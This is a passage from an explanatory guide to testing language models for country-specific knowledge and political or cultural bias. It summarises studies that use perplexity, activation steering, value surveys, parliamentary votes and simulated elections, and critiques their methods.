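A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Perplexity summarises how low those probabilities were for the tokens that actually came next:

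perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ P(token | the tokens before it))

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1, −2 and −3, which average −2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A higher perplexity means that the model gave the text's tokens lower probabilities on average.

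Lerner and Yvon tested five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each. The texts were party programmes, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, in 37 languages altogether. For the programmes and national debates, they measured surprise per character and sampled texts so that every party had a similar mix of lengths. In most languages, a text's predictability depended significantly on the party.

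They then ranked five families of parties by how predictable their programmes were to the models in ten languages, including Danish, Swedish, Finnish, German, Italian and Spanish. The most predictable family in each language got 4 points and the least predictable got 0, so each family would average 2 if the models treated all five equally. Social democratic parties scored 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties scored 0.4 to 0.8.

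The pattern is less consistent within countries. Lerner and Yvon write that in Portugal the models found the radical-left Left Bloc and the far-right Chega hardest to predict. Their figures support this for Chega, whose programme was the least predictable for all ten models. But in parliament the Left Bloc ranked in the middle for predictability, and the Communist Party was always one of the two most predictable parties.

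Perplexity on speeches in the European Parliament doesn't follow a simple left-right pattern either. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 on speeches by the social democratic group and 17.8 on those by the centre-right. Perplexity was higher for the Greens, at 21.0, and for members outside any group, many of them far right, at 21.7. But it was 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group that included Britain's UKIP.

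The differences seem to come from pretraining, since the perplexities of base models and their instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.97 or higher on the European Parliament texts. The differences also seem to have practical effects. Groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse machine translations, although each correlation between perplexity and translation quality was based on only eight groups.

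Perplexity is a less clear measure of country knowledge. It can be low because a party repeats stock phrases, or high because a speech has an unusual style, even when the model can describe the party's positions accurately. High perplexity on a nationalist party's texts is best treated as a warning that the model may also write unconvincingly in the voice of that party's supporters. The test needs the model's token probabilities, which several commercial models don't provide.

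### Knowledge that stays unused

The tests so far all say which country or party the question is about. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much of a model's knowledge goes unused when the prompt doesn't name the country. Each of their questions offered two answers, one American and one local, such as two first names or two cities. They asked the questions in English, French, Turkish, Russian and Bengali, with and without the sentence "I live in" followed by the country. They call the difference the explicit-implicit localization gap. For France it would be:

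gap = P(French answer | English question that names France) − P(French answer | French question that names no country)

For most models the gap was over 10 percentage points. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters and 35 points for the version with 9 billion. The formula changes both the language and whether the prompt names the country, so weak French would also widen the gap. Comparing two prompts in French, only one of which names the country, would isolate the effect of naming it.

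The smaller Gemma seems to have been undecided rather than firmly defaulting to American answers. It chose the French answer in 59.7% of cases when the prompt named no country and in 89.5% when the prompt named France. When the question was in English and named no country, it chose the American answer in 59.9% of cases. With only two options, 59.7% and 59.9% are not much better than guessing.

When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word in front of the question, such as the name of a dish or currency, most of the gap disappeared. A prompt therefore doesn't need to state in full where the user lives to resolve the indecision.

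### Steering a model towards a country

The same study also brought out unused knowledge without naming the country in the prompt, by changing the model's internal activity. This is called activation steering, and the nudges that Han and colleagues gave their models were of the same kind. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many questions that begin with "I live in Turkey" and record its activity, a long list of numbers, at one layer.
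2. Record its activity on the same questions without that sentence.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. Ask a new question that names no country, and add the vector to the activity at that layer while the model answers.

In symbols, if h is the model's activity, v the steering vector and α the strength of the push:

v = average h with the country − average h without it

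steered h = h + αv

In the smaller Gemma, steering raised the share of local answers from 56.0% to 70.1% for Turkey and from 59.7% to 67.2% for France. For Russia, the best vector raised it from 55.1% to 77.6%.

The vector is the same for every question, so it can signal that the setting is Turkish but can't contain the right answer to each one. That knowledge must already have been in the model. The clearest evidence comes from a vector that Veselovsky and colleagues computed only from questions about first names. It raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%.

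Since one of the two options was always American, the vector might only have steered the model away from the American answer. Veselovsky and colleagues checked this with questions whose options came from several cultures and found a similar improvement.

However, steering brought out only part of the available knowledge. It raised the French score by only 7.5 points, while naming the country raised it by about 30. Naming the country is also simpler for testing, and it works on commercial models whose internal activity testers can't access. Steering has an advantage in open-ended writing, where both methods made a model's stories more alike and more stereotypical, but steering did so less.

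### Recognising the country without using it

A model may fail to use local knowledge because it hasn't worked out where the user lives. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests whether models use that knowledge once they have worked out the user's country. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz wrote 4,992 English conversations with users from ten countries, including France, Britain and the United States. In one version, the user mentions the French shop Fnac and gives a phone number in the French format. The user then asks a question about a picture, such as what temperature it shows.

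Most of the questions were about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The score depended only on whether the answer used the right unit for the user, such as Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American. The prompt included an instruction to adapt the answer to the user's background, but no instruction to work out the country first. In a separate run, Miao and colleagues asked the models directly which country the user came from.

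Before any cue appeared, the models almost never identified the country, and they chose the right unit 30 to 60% of the time. With one cue, they identified the country in about 80% of conversations, and with two, they were almost always right. Their choice of unit improved much more slowly. When the user said "I am from France", the gap between the two tasks narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, which still often chose the wrong unit.

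Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering nearly closed the gap for the larger ones, but the smaller ones still lagged behind. So the models generally had both pieces of knowledge, the user's country and its units, but often didn't combine them unless told to.

Without cues, the default again depended on the kind of fact. When the models guessed a country, they most often guessed the United States, and Qwen3-VL 32B did so 94% of the time. Yet they mostly answered in metric units, which are wrong for Americans. For prices, they tended to use American currency, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars.

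These were mostly small models, the newest from 2026, and units are a simple case. A model that overlooks the user's country when choosing a currency might do better or worse on sick pay. The problem doesn't seem limited to English. In a small trial with translated conversations, the language made the user's country obvious, but the models still didn't always give answers that fit that country.

### Finding the fault

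These results suggest a procedure for finding out why a model gives Danes the wrong answer. The tester asks the same question in three ways, each in a new chat. Suppose the question is who pays for a visit to the doctor:

1. **Country named.** Ask in Danish who pays for a visit to the doctor in Denmark.
2. **Cues only.** Let the user mention, in Danish, shopping at Netto and paying in kroner, then ask who pays for a visit to the doctor.
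3. **Language alone.** Ask the question in Danish with no other information.

The pattern of right and wrong answers points to the fault:

| Country named | Cues only | Language alone | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the fact or has trouble with Danish |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model has the fact but doesn't connect the cues with it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model has the fact but doesn't take Danish as a sign of Denmark |
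| Right | Right | Right | None on this question |

If all three answers are wrong, the tester should ask again in English and name Denmark. If that answer is right, the problem is the model's Danish. If only the version that names Denmark gets a right answer, the tester should repeat the conversation with the cues and ask where the user probably lives. If the answer is Denmark, the model has the fault that Miao and colleagues found, and telling it to identify the country before answering may help. If the answer is the United States or "I don't know", the model has missed the cues.

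Any other pattern, such as a right answer from the language alone and a wrong one with the country named, is probably chance. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so each version of a question needs several runs. A single question is also weak evidence about the model as a whole. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points.

The questions should be open-ended and have different answers for Denmark and the United States. The tester should record which country each wrong answer fits. Where the subject allows, asking the same questions about the United States, with the country named, shows whether the model is weaker on Denmark or weak on the subject in general.

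## Comparing a model's values with American and local opinion

Opinion questions have no correct answers, but a tester can compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries. For example, a tester can check whether the model supports same-sex marriage about as often as Danes do, or as Americans do. This requires surveys in which people in many countries answer the same questions. Two common sources are the World Values Survey, an academic project on beliefs and values, and the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

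### The first comparisons

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,203 Pew questions and 353 from the World Values Survey into a test called GlobalOpinionQA. They put the questions to one of Anthropic's chat models and recorded the probability it gave each answer option. For each country, they took the share of people who had chosen each option. They then scored the match on every question and averaged the scores:

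similarity = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance

To calculate the distance, a tester averages the two sets of shares, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they don't overlap at all. A model that always answers yes has a similarity (1 minus the distance) of about 0.77 to a country where 90% say yes and 0.44 to a country that is evenly split.

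By default, the model's answers were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish made little difference. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers closer to opinion in that country, though they sometimes relied on stereotypes.

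The country with the highest similarity score may still be a poor match for the model. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. The model was closer to the Americans, but its answer was more one-sided than that of almost any population.

The measure also mixes the direction of opinion with the amount of disagreement. A model that picked its answers at random would score as most similar to the country whose opinions were most evenly divided. GlobalOpinionQA is now mainly of historical interest because its results come from a single 2023 model, trained mostly on English text and on ratings from North Americans.

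### Ten imagined Danes

Rystrøm and colleagues designed their test to compare American with local opinion directly, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It has five steps:

1. **Summarise the survey.** For each topic in the joint World and European Values Surveys, calculate the share of people in favour, weighted so that the sample matches the population. If 80% of Danes support same-sex marriage, Denmark's "value polarity score" on that topic is 0.8.
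2. **Ask the model to imagine a survey.** The prompt asks what ten random people would say about the topic, without naming a country.
3. **Label the ten answers.** Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, marks each as for, against or neither. With seven for, one against and two neither, the model's score is 7/8, or 0.875.
4. **Compare the scores across topics.** The model's alignment with a country is the rank correlation between its scores and the country's. It is high when the topics that are most popular in the model's imagined surveys are also the most popular in the country.
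5. **Compare the two alignments.** A regression estimates how much better each model, in each language, matches American opinion than local opinion.

Rystrøm and colleagues ask the model for ten people's views because models questioned directly tend to agree too readily. They don't name a country in the prompt because real users rarely mention their nationality. To check the labelling, they labelled 200 statements by hand and agreed with GPT-4.1 mini's labels on 91% of them.

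The regression in the last step has this form:

alignment = baseline + US + (model × language) + (US × model × language) + error

The baseline is a set of random scores. "US" is 1 when the comparison is with Americans and 0 when it is with the local population. A positive coefficient on the last product, US × model × language, means US-centric bias. Suppose a model's Danish answers correlate at 0.62 with Danish opinion and at 0.57 with American opinion, and random scores favour neither country. The coefficient is then −0.05, a slight lean towards Denmark.

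| Language | Local opinion | Models with US-centric bias |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | Denmark | 1 of 9 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | 0 of 9 |
| English | Other English-speaking countries, such as Britain and Kenya | 9 of 9 |
| Portuguese | Portugal and Brazil | 9 of 9 |

This is probably the best evidence against the claim that models express American values in every language. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that Danish and Dutch training text protects a model from American bias because it is culturally uniform, whereas Portuguese text comes from several countries.

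That explanation is plausible, but two languages of each kind are not enough to establish it. Portugal and Brazil also differ a good deal in their values. A model whose answers in Portuguese fall between the two would match neither very well, which could make the United States look closer. Europeans who write to chatbots in English seem to get answers closer to American opinion than to, say, British opinion.

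### Noise and language skill

When Rystrøm and colleagues asked about the same topic repeatedly, the models' scores varied a lot. The researchers measured self-consistency as the correlation between repeated sets of scores. Repeated samples of human respondents gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. The models were generally less consistent, especially in languages other than English.

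Inconsistent answers can hide an American lean. Suppose a model's answers would correlate at 0.9 with American opinion and 0.8 with Danish opinion if they were stable. If noise reduces both correlations by 40%, they become 0.54 and 0.48, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The regression for US-centric bias does not correct for this, so it is more likely to miss a lean in Danish than in English. However, noise alone would not turn an American lean into a local one, and most of the models matched Danes and Dutch people at least as well as Americans.

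The rank correlation also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure how far the model's percentages are from the real ones. Suppose 90%, 60% and 30% of Danes support three policies, and a model simulating Danes puts support at 60%, 50% and 40%. The order is the same, so the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model has shrunk the differences between the policies by two thirds. GlobalOpinionQA's measure would have detected this error. A tester should therefore report both the rank correlation and the size of the errors.

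Rystrøm and colleagues used a second regression, which did correct for consistency, to test whether models that are better at Danish have more Danish values. They measured language skill with standard benchmarks and estimated its relationship with alignment separately for each model family.

| Model family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
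| AI2's OLMo | Positive | Positive | None | None |
| OpenAI's GPT | None | None | Negative | Negative |

("None" means no statistically significant relationship.) The results cover only nine models in three families, so the differences between families may be due to chance. Even so, they show that a model's Danish benchmark score can't substitute for testing its values. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill helps weak models follow the instructions at all, but that beyond some point other influences matter more, such as the preferences of developers and raters.

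All nine models are old. The OpenAI models that Rystrøm and colleagues tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the newest of which is from 2024. A tester can reuse the method but shouldn't assume that a current model would get the same result in Danish. The survey data, from 2017 to 2022, will also need updating.

### Polish and Swedish answers about abortion

If Danish text gives a model some Danish values, the languages of countries that disagree strongly should produce different answers. Abortion in Poland and Sweden is a good test case. According to Pew figures quoted by the news site Notes from Poland (2025), 36% of Poles and 4% of Swedes say abortion should be illegal, the highest and lowest shares among ten European countries.

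In *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, Walker and Timoneda (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" in Polish, Swedish and English, 500 times per language and model. Human coders then marked each completion as liberal (such as "in charge of her own body") or not liberal (such as "guilty of murder").

| Language | GPT-3.5, liberal answers | GPT-4, liberal answers |
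|---|---|---|
| Polish | 109 (22%) | 161 (32%) |
| Swedish | 147 (29%) | 213 (43%) |
| English | 129 (26%) | 448 (90%) |

Both models gave more liberal answers in Swedish than in Polish. The paper also gives predicted probabilities, such as 0.434 for Polish and 0.534 for Swedish with GPT-3.5, which are the source of the "23% more likely" in the news report. These probabilities are nearly twice the shares in the table, so the counts are safer to use. The coders grouped neutral completions with hostile ones, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean conservative answers. But words such as "murderer" and "monster" were more common in Polish.

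The same method worked for an issue on which few Americans have an opinion. When asked to complete "The independence of Catalonia will be", GPT-3.5 gave 169 answers against independence in Spanish and 64 in Catalan, while GPT-4 gave 84 in Spanish and 14 in Catalan. Catalan speakers are more likely than other Spaniards to support independence, so the models seem to have picked up this disagreement within Spain from the language alone.

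Walker and Timoneda also asked the models to place 377 tweets by members of the US Congress, translated into Polish and Swedish, on a left-right scale. The models called the tweets left-leaning more often in Swedish. Walker and Timoneda interpret this as a more liberal output, but labeling a text left-wing doesn't express a left-wing opinion. Swedes are used to a large welfare state, so a model that judged tweets as Swedes do might well call an American Democrat's tweet centrist.

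The abortion result relies on only one prompt per language, which is a weakness. The Polish prompt is in the past tense, while the Swedish one is in the present tense and ends with an extra word, "det" ("it" or "that"). Running each prompt 500 times reduces chance variation but can't separate the effect of the language from that of the wording.

### How much the wording matters

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used many wordings, so it could compare the effect of wording with the effect of language. It tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and healthcare. The models included GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large. The languages included English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Greek, but no Nordic languages.

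For every combination of model, language and topic, they asked the model for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against. The classifier then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two. Their average position is the "neutral point", which shows whether the model's supposedly neutral text is more like the passages in favour or those against.

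Only 12% of the variation in these positions depended on the model, the language or the topic. Within that 12%, language accounted for about five times as much variation as the choice of model. The other 88% was variation among the ten neutral passages for the same model, language and topic. It did not shrink when Amayuelas and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' output, so it came mainly from the wording of the prompts. Comparisons that use one sentence per language, like the one about abortion, could therefore easily give different results if the sentence were worded differently.

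The effect of language depended almost entirely on the topic. On immigration, neutral passages in German and French leaned in favour, while those in English leaned against. On gender, the English passages leaned in favour. No language was consistently more conservative, so a tester could not apply the same correction to all answers in German.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether these patterns reflect national debates by comparing the neutral points with the World Values Survey on 11 topics. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a real link. The healthcare result, for example, looks like the influence of American politics, because English passages leaned further towards the case against than those in any other language.

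The study also used only one translation of each prompt. As a partial check, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Language probably has an effect beyond word choice, but it is unclear whether that effect is related to what speakers of the language think.

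### Whether opinions transfer between languages

A model might learn separate opinions from each language's texts, or it might express one set of opinions in every language. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested this in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They asked 15 models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites and varied the wording to see which models gave stable answers. Only six passed at least half of the stability checks, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

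These six models gave nearly the same answers in all five languages. Their overall left-right position in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their position in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

Similar answers across languages don't prove that opinions transfer, because a model could have learned similar opinions separately in each language. Weeber and colleagues therefore changed the models' opinions in English only and checked whether the other languages followed. They took 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing. They used these statements to train Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, to prefer either the left-wing or the right-wing response to each one.

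The answers shifted in all five languages, mostly by similar amounts. The only significant difference between languages was on the welfare state, in the right-trained version of Llama. When Weeber and colleagues asked the models to write short texts instead of choosing an answer, the left-trained versions also wrote more left-wing texts than the right-trained ones.

This experiment makes it more plausible that American raters could influence answers in other languages, since training on English preferences changed a model's German answers. But it used two small models and deliberately one-sided data, and tested only large Western languages. In commercial models, changes in English answers may carry over less to other languages. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share of liberal answers about abortion rose by 64 percentage points in English but by only 10 in Polish and 13 in Swedish. Walker and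 Timoneda attribute the rise to OpenAI's filtering, but the two models also differ in size and training data, so the cause is uncertain.

The choice of issue explains part of the disagreement between these studies. Walker and Timoneda picked issues on which the populations differ sharply, whereas Weeber and colleagues averaged over many statements. If language pushes a model to the left on one topic and to the right on another, as the neutral points suggest, the shifts will offset each other in the average. The environmental result appeared only when Weeber and colleagues looked at separate policy areas. A tester should therefore report each question on which Danes and Americans disagree separately.

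### Flattened differences in newer models

The newest large comparison concerns everyday behaviour instead of politics. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of behaviour in 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations.

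Eriksson and colleagues named each society in the prompt and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate its average rating. The estimates varied far too little between societies, with a standard deviation only 43 to 49% of that in the survey. The models also often misjudged which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking.

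Asking in the local language helped a little. In a trial with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it restored 22 to 69% of the missing spread, depending on the model, and raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. Eriksson and colleagues then asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The extra differences that came with the local language matched the survey better than those from English prompts in two of the models, but not in the other two.

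The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of respondents were students and the samples were not nationally representative. However, the students' averages were almost identical to those of all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. None of the four models is its developer's latest, but they are much newer than the models used in the studies of Danish and Polish.

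### Flattening or American-centrism?

A model that understates the differences between countries could be American-centric, starting from American norms and adjusting too little for each country. It could also be generally cautious, starting from a worldwide average. The spread of its estimates can't show which, because moving every country's estimate halfway towards any fixed point halves the spread, whether that point is the United States or the average.

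Eriksson and colleagues tested four models on a version of the task that named no society. In three of them, these default ratings were closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to its estimates for any other society. In the fourth, the United States was second closest. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain were also close. The prompts were in English, so this pattern may partly reflect an assumption about English speakers in general.

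When the default ratings were compared with the actual survey results, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in similarity, depending on the model. The default ratings were therefore closer to the model's picture of Americans than to Americans' survey answers. A test that only compares a model with survey data could miss such a default because the model's picture of the United States is inaccurate.

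The default was also fairly weak. It differed from the model's American estimates by 0.11 to 0.20 points and from the average of its estimates for all 90 societies by 0.19 to 0.30. These differences are small on a scale that spans five points, partly because the models gave similar estimates for all the societies.

The models leaned towards their portrayal of the United States when the prompt named no country. Once a country was named, the main problem was flattening, which the results don't link to the United States in particular. The two problems need different remedies, because telling a model that the user is Danish may remove an American default, but the model may still underestimate how much Danes differ from other people.

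A tester can tell whether a model skews its estimates of Danish opinion towards American opinion or towards the international average by using questions on which Danish opinion falls between the two. Suppose 40% of Americans and 60% of Danes approve of something, and the average across many countries is 80%. A model that estimates Danish approval at 50% has skewed towards American opinion, while one that estimates it at 70% has skewed towards the average. If Danish approval were 80% and the average 60%, both errors would lower the estimate, so the question couldn't distinguish them.

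The tester should also ask the model to estimate American approval. A model that pulls all its estimates towards the average will put American approval too close to the average as well, at perhaps 50 or 60%. It is stronger evidence of American-centrism if the model estimates American approval correctly but repeatedly shifts its Danish estimates towards the American figure.

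## Placing a model among a country's political parties

Surveys can show whether a model's opinions are closer to those of Danes or Americans, but Danes also disagree among themselves, and their parliament has about a dozen parties. To find out which Danish voters a model resembles, a tester has to compare it with those parties, and tests built for American politics do this badly.

### Why American scales mislead

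The word "liberal" can mislead, because an American liberal is on the left, whereas Denmark's liberal party, Venstre, is on the centre-right. If a model's answer in Danish describes its views as liberal, the word could have either meaning.

The choice of issues also matters. Gun control separates Democrats from Republicans very well, but few Danes choose a party because of it, so a model's answer doesn't help to place it among Danish parties. An American questionnaire leaves out issues that divide European parties, such as how far Dutch farmers must cut their nitrogen emissions.

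Even with local issues, a single left-right scale hides many differences between European parties, so political scientists often place them on two scales. The economic scale runs from left to right, and the cultural scale runs from "GAL" (green, alternative, libertarian) to "TAN" (traditional, authoritarian, nationalist). In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate parties from 0 to 10 on both scales.

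A party that wants higher pensions, more public health care and much less immigration, as the Danish People's Party often has, might get 3 from experts on economics and 8 on culture. A party that wants lower taxes and more immigration might get 8 and 3. Both average 5.5, so a single scale puts them in the same place, next to a party that is moderate on everything. A model that supported the welfare state and opposed immigration would also look centrist. This problem is smaller in the United States, where the two big parties' economic and cultural positions mostly go together.

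### Votes on real motions

Voting advice websites and political compass tests usually have only 20 to 65 statements, which experts pick by hand. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) gets more material by collecting motions that three national parliaments had voted on.

| Country | Motions | Years | Parties | Models agreed most with | Models agreed least with |
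|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 | Socialists (SP), Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK | The far-right PVV and FvD |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 | Left-wing parties | The conservative PP and far-right Vox |

Chen and colleagues kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the introduction often argues for that action. They told each model to vote for or against each motion and compared its votes with those of every party. On Spanish motions, the models could also abstain, as Spanish members can. The study covered eight general models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all released in 2024 or earlier. A Norwegian model tested on the Norwegian motions and a Spanish model tested on the Spanish motions followed the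 same pattern as the general models.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the two Chapel Hill scales. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's expert ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The regression fit well. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings by fitting the regression to the others, the predictions explained 81 to 97% of the variation. However, they had only nine parties to fit it to in Norway and at most 15 in the Netherlands.

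On these maps, the models were close to the progressive parties in Norway. In Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties. In the Netherlands they scored about 4 to 6 on economics, in the same range as the centre-left parties, but 5 to 6 on culture, where GroenLinks-PvdA and the social-liberal D66 score 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues describe the models as culturally progressive in all three countries, but their Dutch map doesn't support this.

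The Dutch map is also hard to reconcile with the models' high agreement with Dutch left-wing parties. A tendency to vote "for" might partly explain the mismatch. Suppose a left-wing party votes for 70% of motions and a right-wing party for 40%. A model that votes for every motion would agree with the first party 70% of the time and with the second 40%, even if it had no political leaning. A tester can check for this by adding two imaginary members of parliament to the comparison, one who votes for every motion and one who votes at random. If a model is close to either of them on the map, its position is weak evidence of a political leaning.

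Rewording the instruction changed some of the smaller models' votes in the Dutch and Norwegian tests, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini stayed highly stable and the overall pattern persisted. However, rewording would not remove a tendency to agree.

### The effect of a party's name

The same motions can show whether a model reacts to a party or to its proposals. Chen and colleagues put each motion to the models again, this time naming a party as its source, and repeated this for every party in the parliament. They measured the change with an "entity bias index":

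index = (share of motions supported with the party named − share supported with no party named) × 100

If a model supports 60% of motions with no party named and 45% when the same motions are attributed to Vox, the index for Vox is −15. Because the text of the motions stays the same, a general tendency to vote "for" largely cancels out.

Naming a right-wing party lowered support in most models. The effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries, while for GPT-3.5 it appeared mainly with the PVV and Vox. Naming nearly any Norwegian party lowered Mistral 7B's support, but naming Dutch or Spanish parties hardly changed it. NorskGPT favoured the Socialist Left and gave less support to both the far-left Red party and the Conservatives.

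This is better evidence of a lean against the right than the agreement scores are. But it doesn't distinguish an American view of these parties from a European one, because many Dutch and Spanish voters would also distrust a motion from the PVV or Vox.

### Ten virtual elections

*LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (Ricciuti, 2025) builds on an American experiment that asked models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Ricciuti asked each of four models to vote 100 times in each of ten European countries, choosing between one candidate of the left and one of the right. He reversed the candidates' order in half of the runs. The table gives the votes for the left and right candidates, and the rest are refusals.

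| Country | Candidates (left, right) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Scholz, Merz | 86–0 | 96–3 | 94–6 | 98–2 |
| France | Mélenchon, Le Pen | 21–0 | 6–0 | 93–7 | 100–0 |
| Italy | Schlein, Meloni | 71–0 | 21–70 | 49–51 | 72–28 |
| Spain | Sánchez, Abascal | 49–0 | 99–0 | 99–1 | 99–1 |
| Poland | Czarzasty, Kaczyński | 7–0 | 57–2 | 47–53 | 74–26 |
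| Romania | Ciolacu, Cîțu | 62–0 | 100–0 | 62–38 | 100–0 |
| Netherlands | Klaver, Wilders | 61–0 | 95–0 | 68–32 | 51–49 |
| Belgium | Magnette, De Wever | 77–4 | 91–9 | 51–49 | 79–21 |
| Czechia | Hamáček, Okamura | 24–7 | 79–2 | 62–38 | 50–50 |
| Sweden | Andersson, Åkesson | 41–0 | 90–0 | 82–18 | 99–1 |

The left candidate clearly won 27 of the 40 contests and the right candidate only one, when Claude chose Giorgia Meloni. The others were ties or mostly refusals. (Ricciuti lists Poland as a left-wing win for GPT-4o, but the model refused 93 times out of 100.)

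Several of the ties are suspiciously exact. Each candidate came first in the prompt in half of the runs, so a model that always picked the first name would score 50–50. Gemini's even results in the Netherlands and Czechia may therefore reflect the order of the names rather than an equal preference for the two candidates.

The design applies the American two-candidate contest to countries that don't vote that way. A Dutch voter who dislikes Geert Wilders has many alternatives besides Jesse Klaver. In Belgium, Paul Magnette's party is French-speaking and Bart De Wever's is Dutch-speaking, so they mostly compete for different voters. The pairs also differ in how far right the right-wing candidate is. In Germany it was Friedrich Merz, a mainstream conservative, but in France, Spain, the Netherlands, Czechia and Sweden it was a politician of the radical right. The test therefore couldn't show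 whether a model would vote for a Swedish Moderate or a Dutch Christian Democrat. The German result is the clearest sign of a lean to the left that goes beyond rejecting the radical right.

In a second experiment, Ricciuti told the models to vote as a "very stupid and ignorant person". GPT-4o mostly refused, but the other models moved sharply to the right. Claude, which had voted for Klaver 95 times, now voted for Wilders 93 times. Gemini was an exception in Spain, where it still chose Pedro Sánchez in 97 runs. When the persona was very intelligent and knowledgeable, the votes mostly stayed on the left. So the models seem to associate right-wing voting with ignorance, which matters to anyone using them to simulate less educated voters.

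### Politicians' own posts

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, built a benchmark called WorldPOLL from posts on X by governing and opposition politicians. They collected posts in 27 countries but dropped four that had too few usable posts. The remaining 23 include France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Spain and Britain. Each country has 100 posts from the government side and 100 from the opposition, for a total of 4,600.

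Osman and colleagues showed each post to a model with seven different prompts. For five of them, the model chose from a fixed set of answers to questions such as whether it agreed with the post or supported its view. For the other two, it wrote a reply and a comment, which a second model labelled as supporting, opposing, neutral or unsure. The researchers discarded a post if the model's stance changed too much between prompts.

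A model's fixed answers, reply and comment often disagreed. A closer look at Gemma 3 12B started with 2,000 posts and kept the 1,460 on which the fixed-answer prompts mostly agreed. The fixed answers, the reply and the comment matched on only 49% of those. Some of the disagreement came from weakly worded replies or from posts that made little sense without their context.

Osman and colleagues report results for the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine. Most models supported the Democrats' posts more than the Republicans'. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supported 4% of posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%. It supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2%. Two models seemed to agree with almost anyone. DictaLM, from Israel, never opposed any group, and EuroLLM, a European model, supported every group's posts more often than it opposed them.

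The design sensibly avoids a left-right scale, but dividing politicians into government and opposition creates a similar problem in much of Europe. The French opposition includes both the radical left and Marine Le Pen's party, so averaging across it would hide the difference a tester wants to see. Germany and Britain also both changed government during the period the posts cover, January 2023 to April 2026. For a European country, scoring each party separately would be more useful. Keeping the posts in their original language would also help, since Osman and colleagues translated them all into English.

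### Chatbots as Dutch voting advisers

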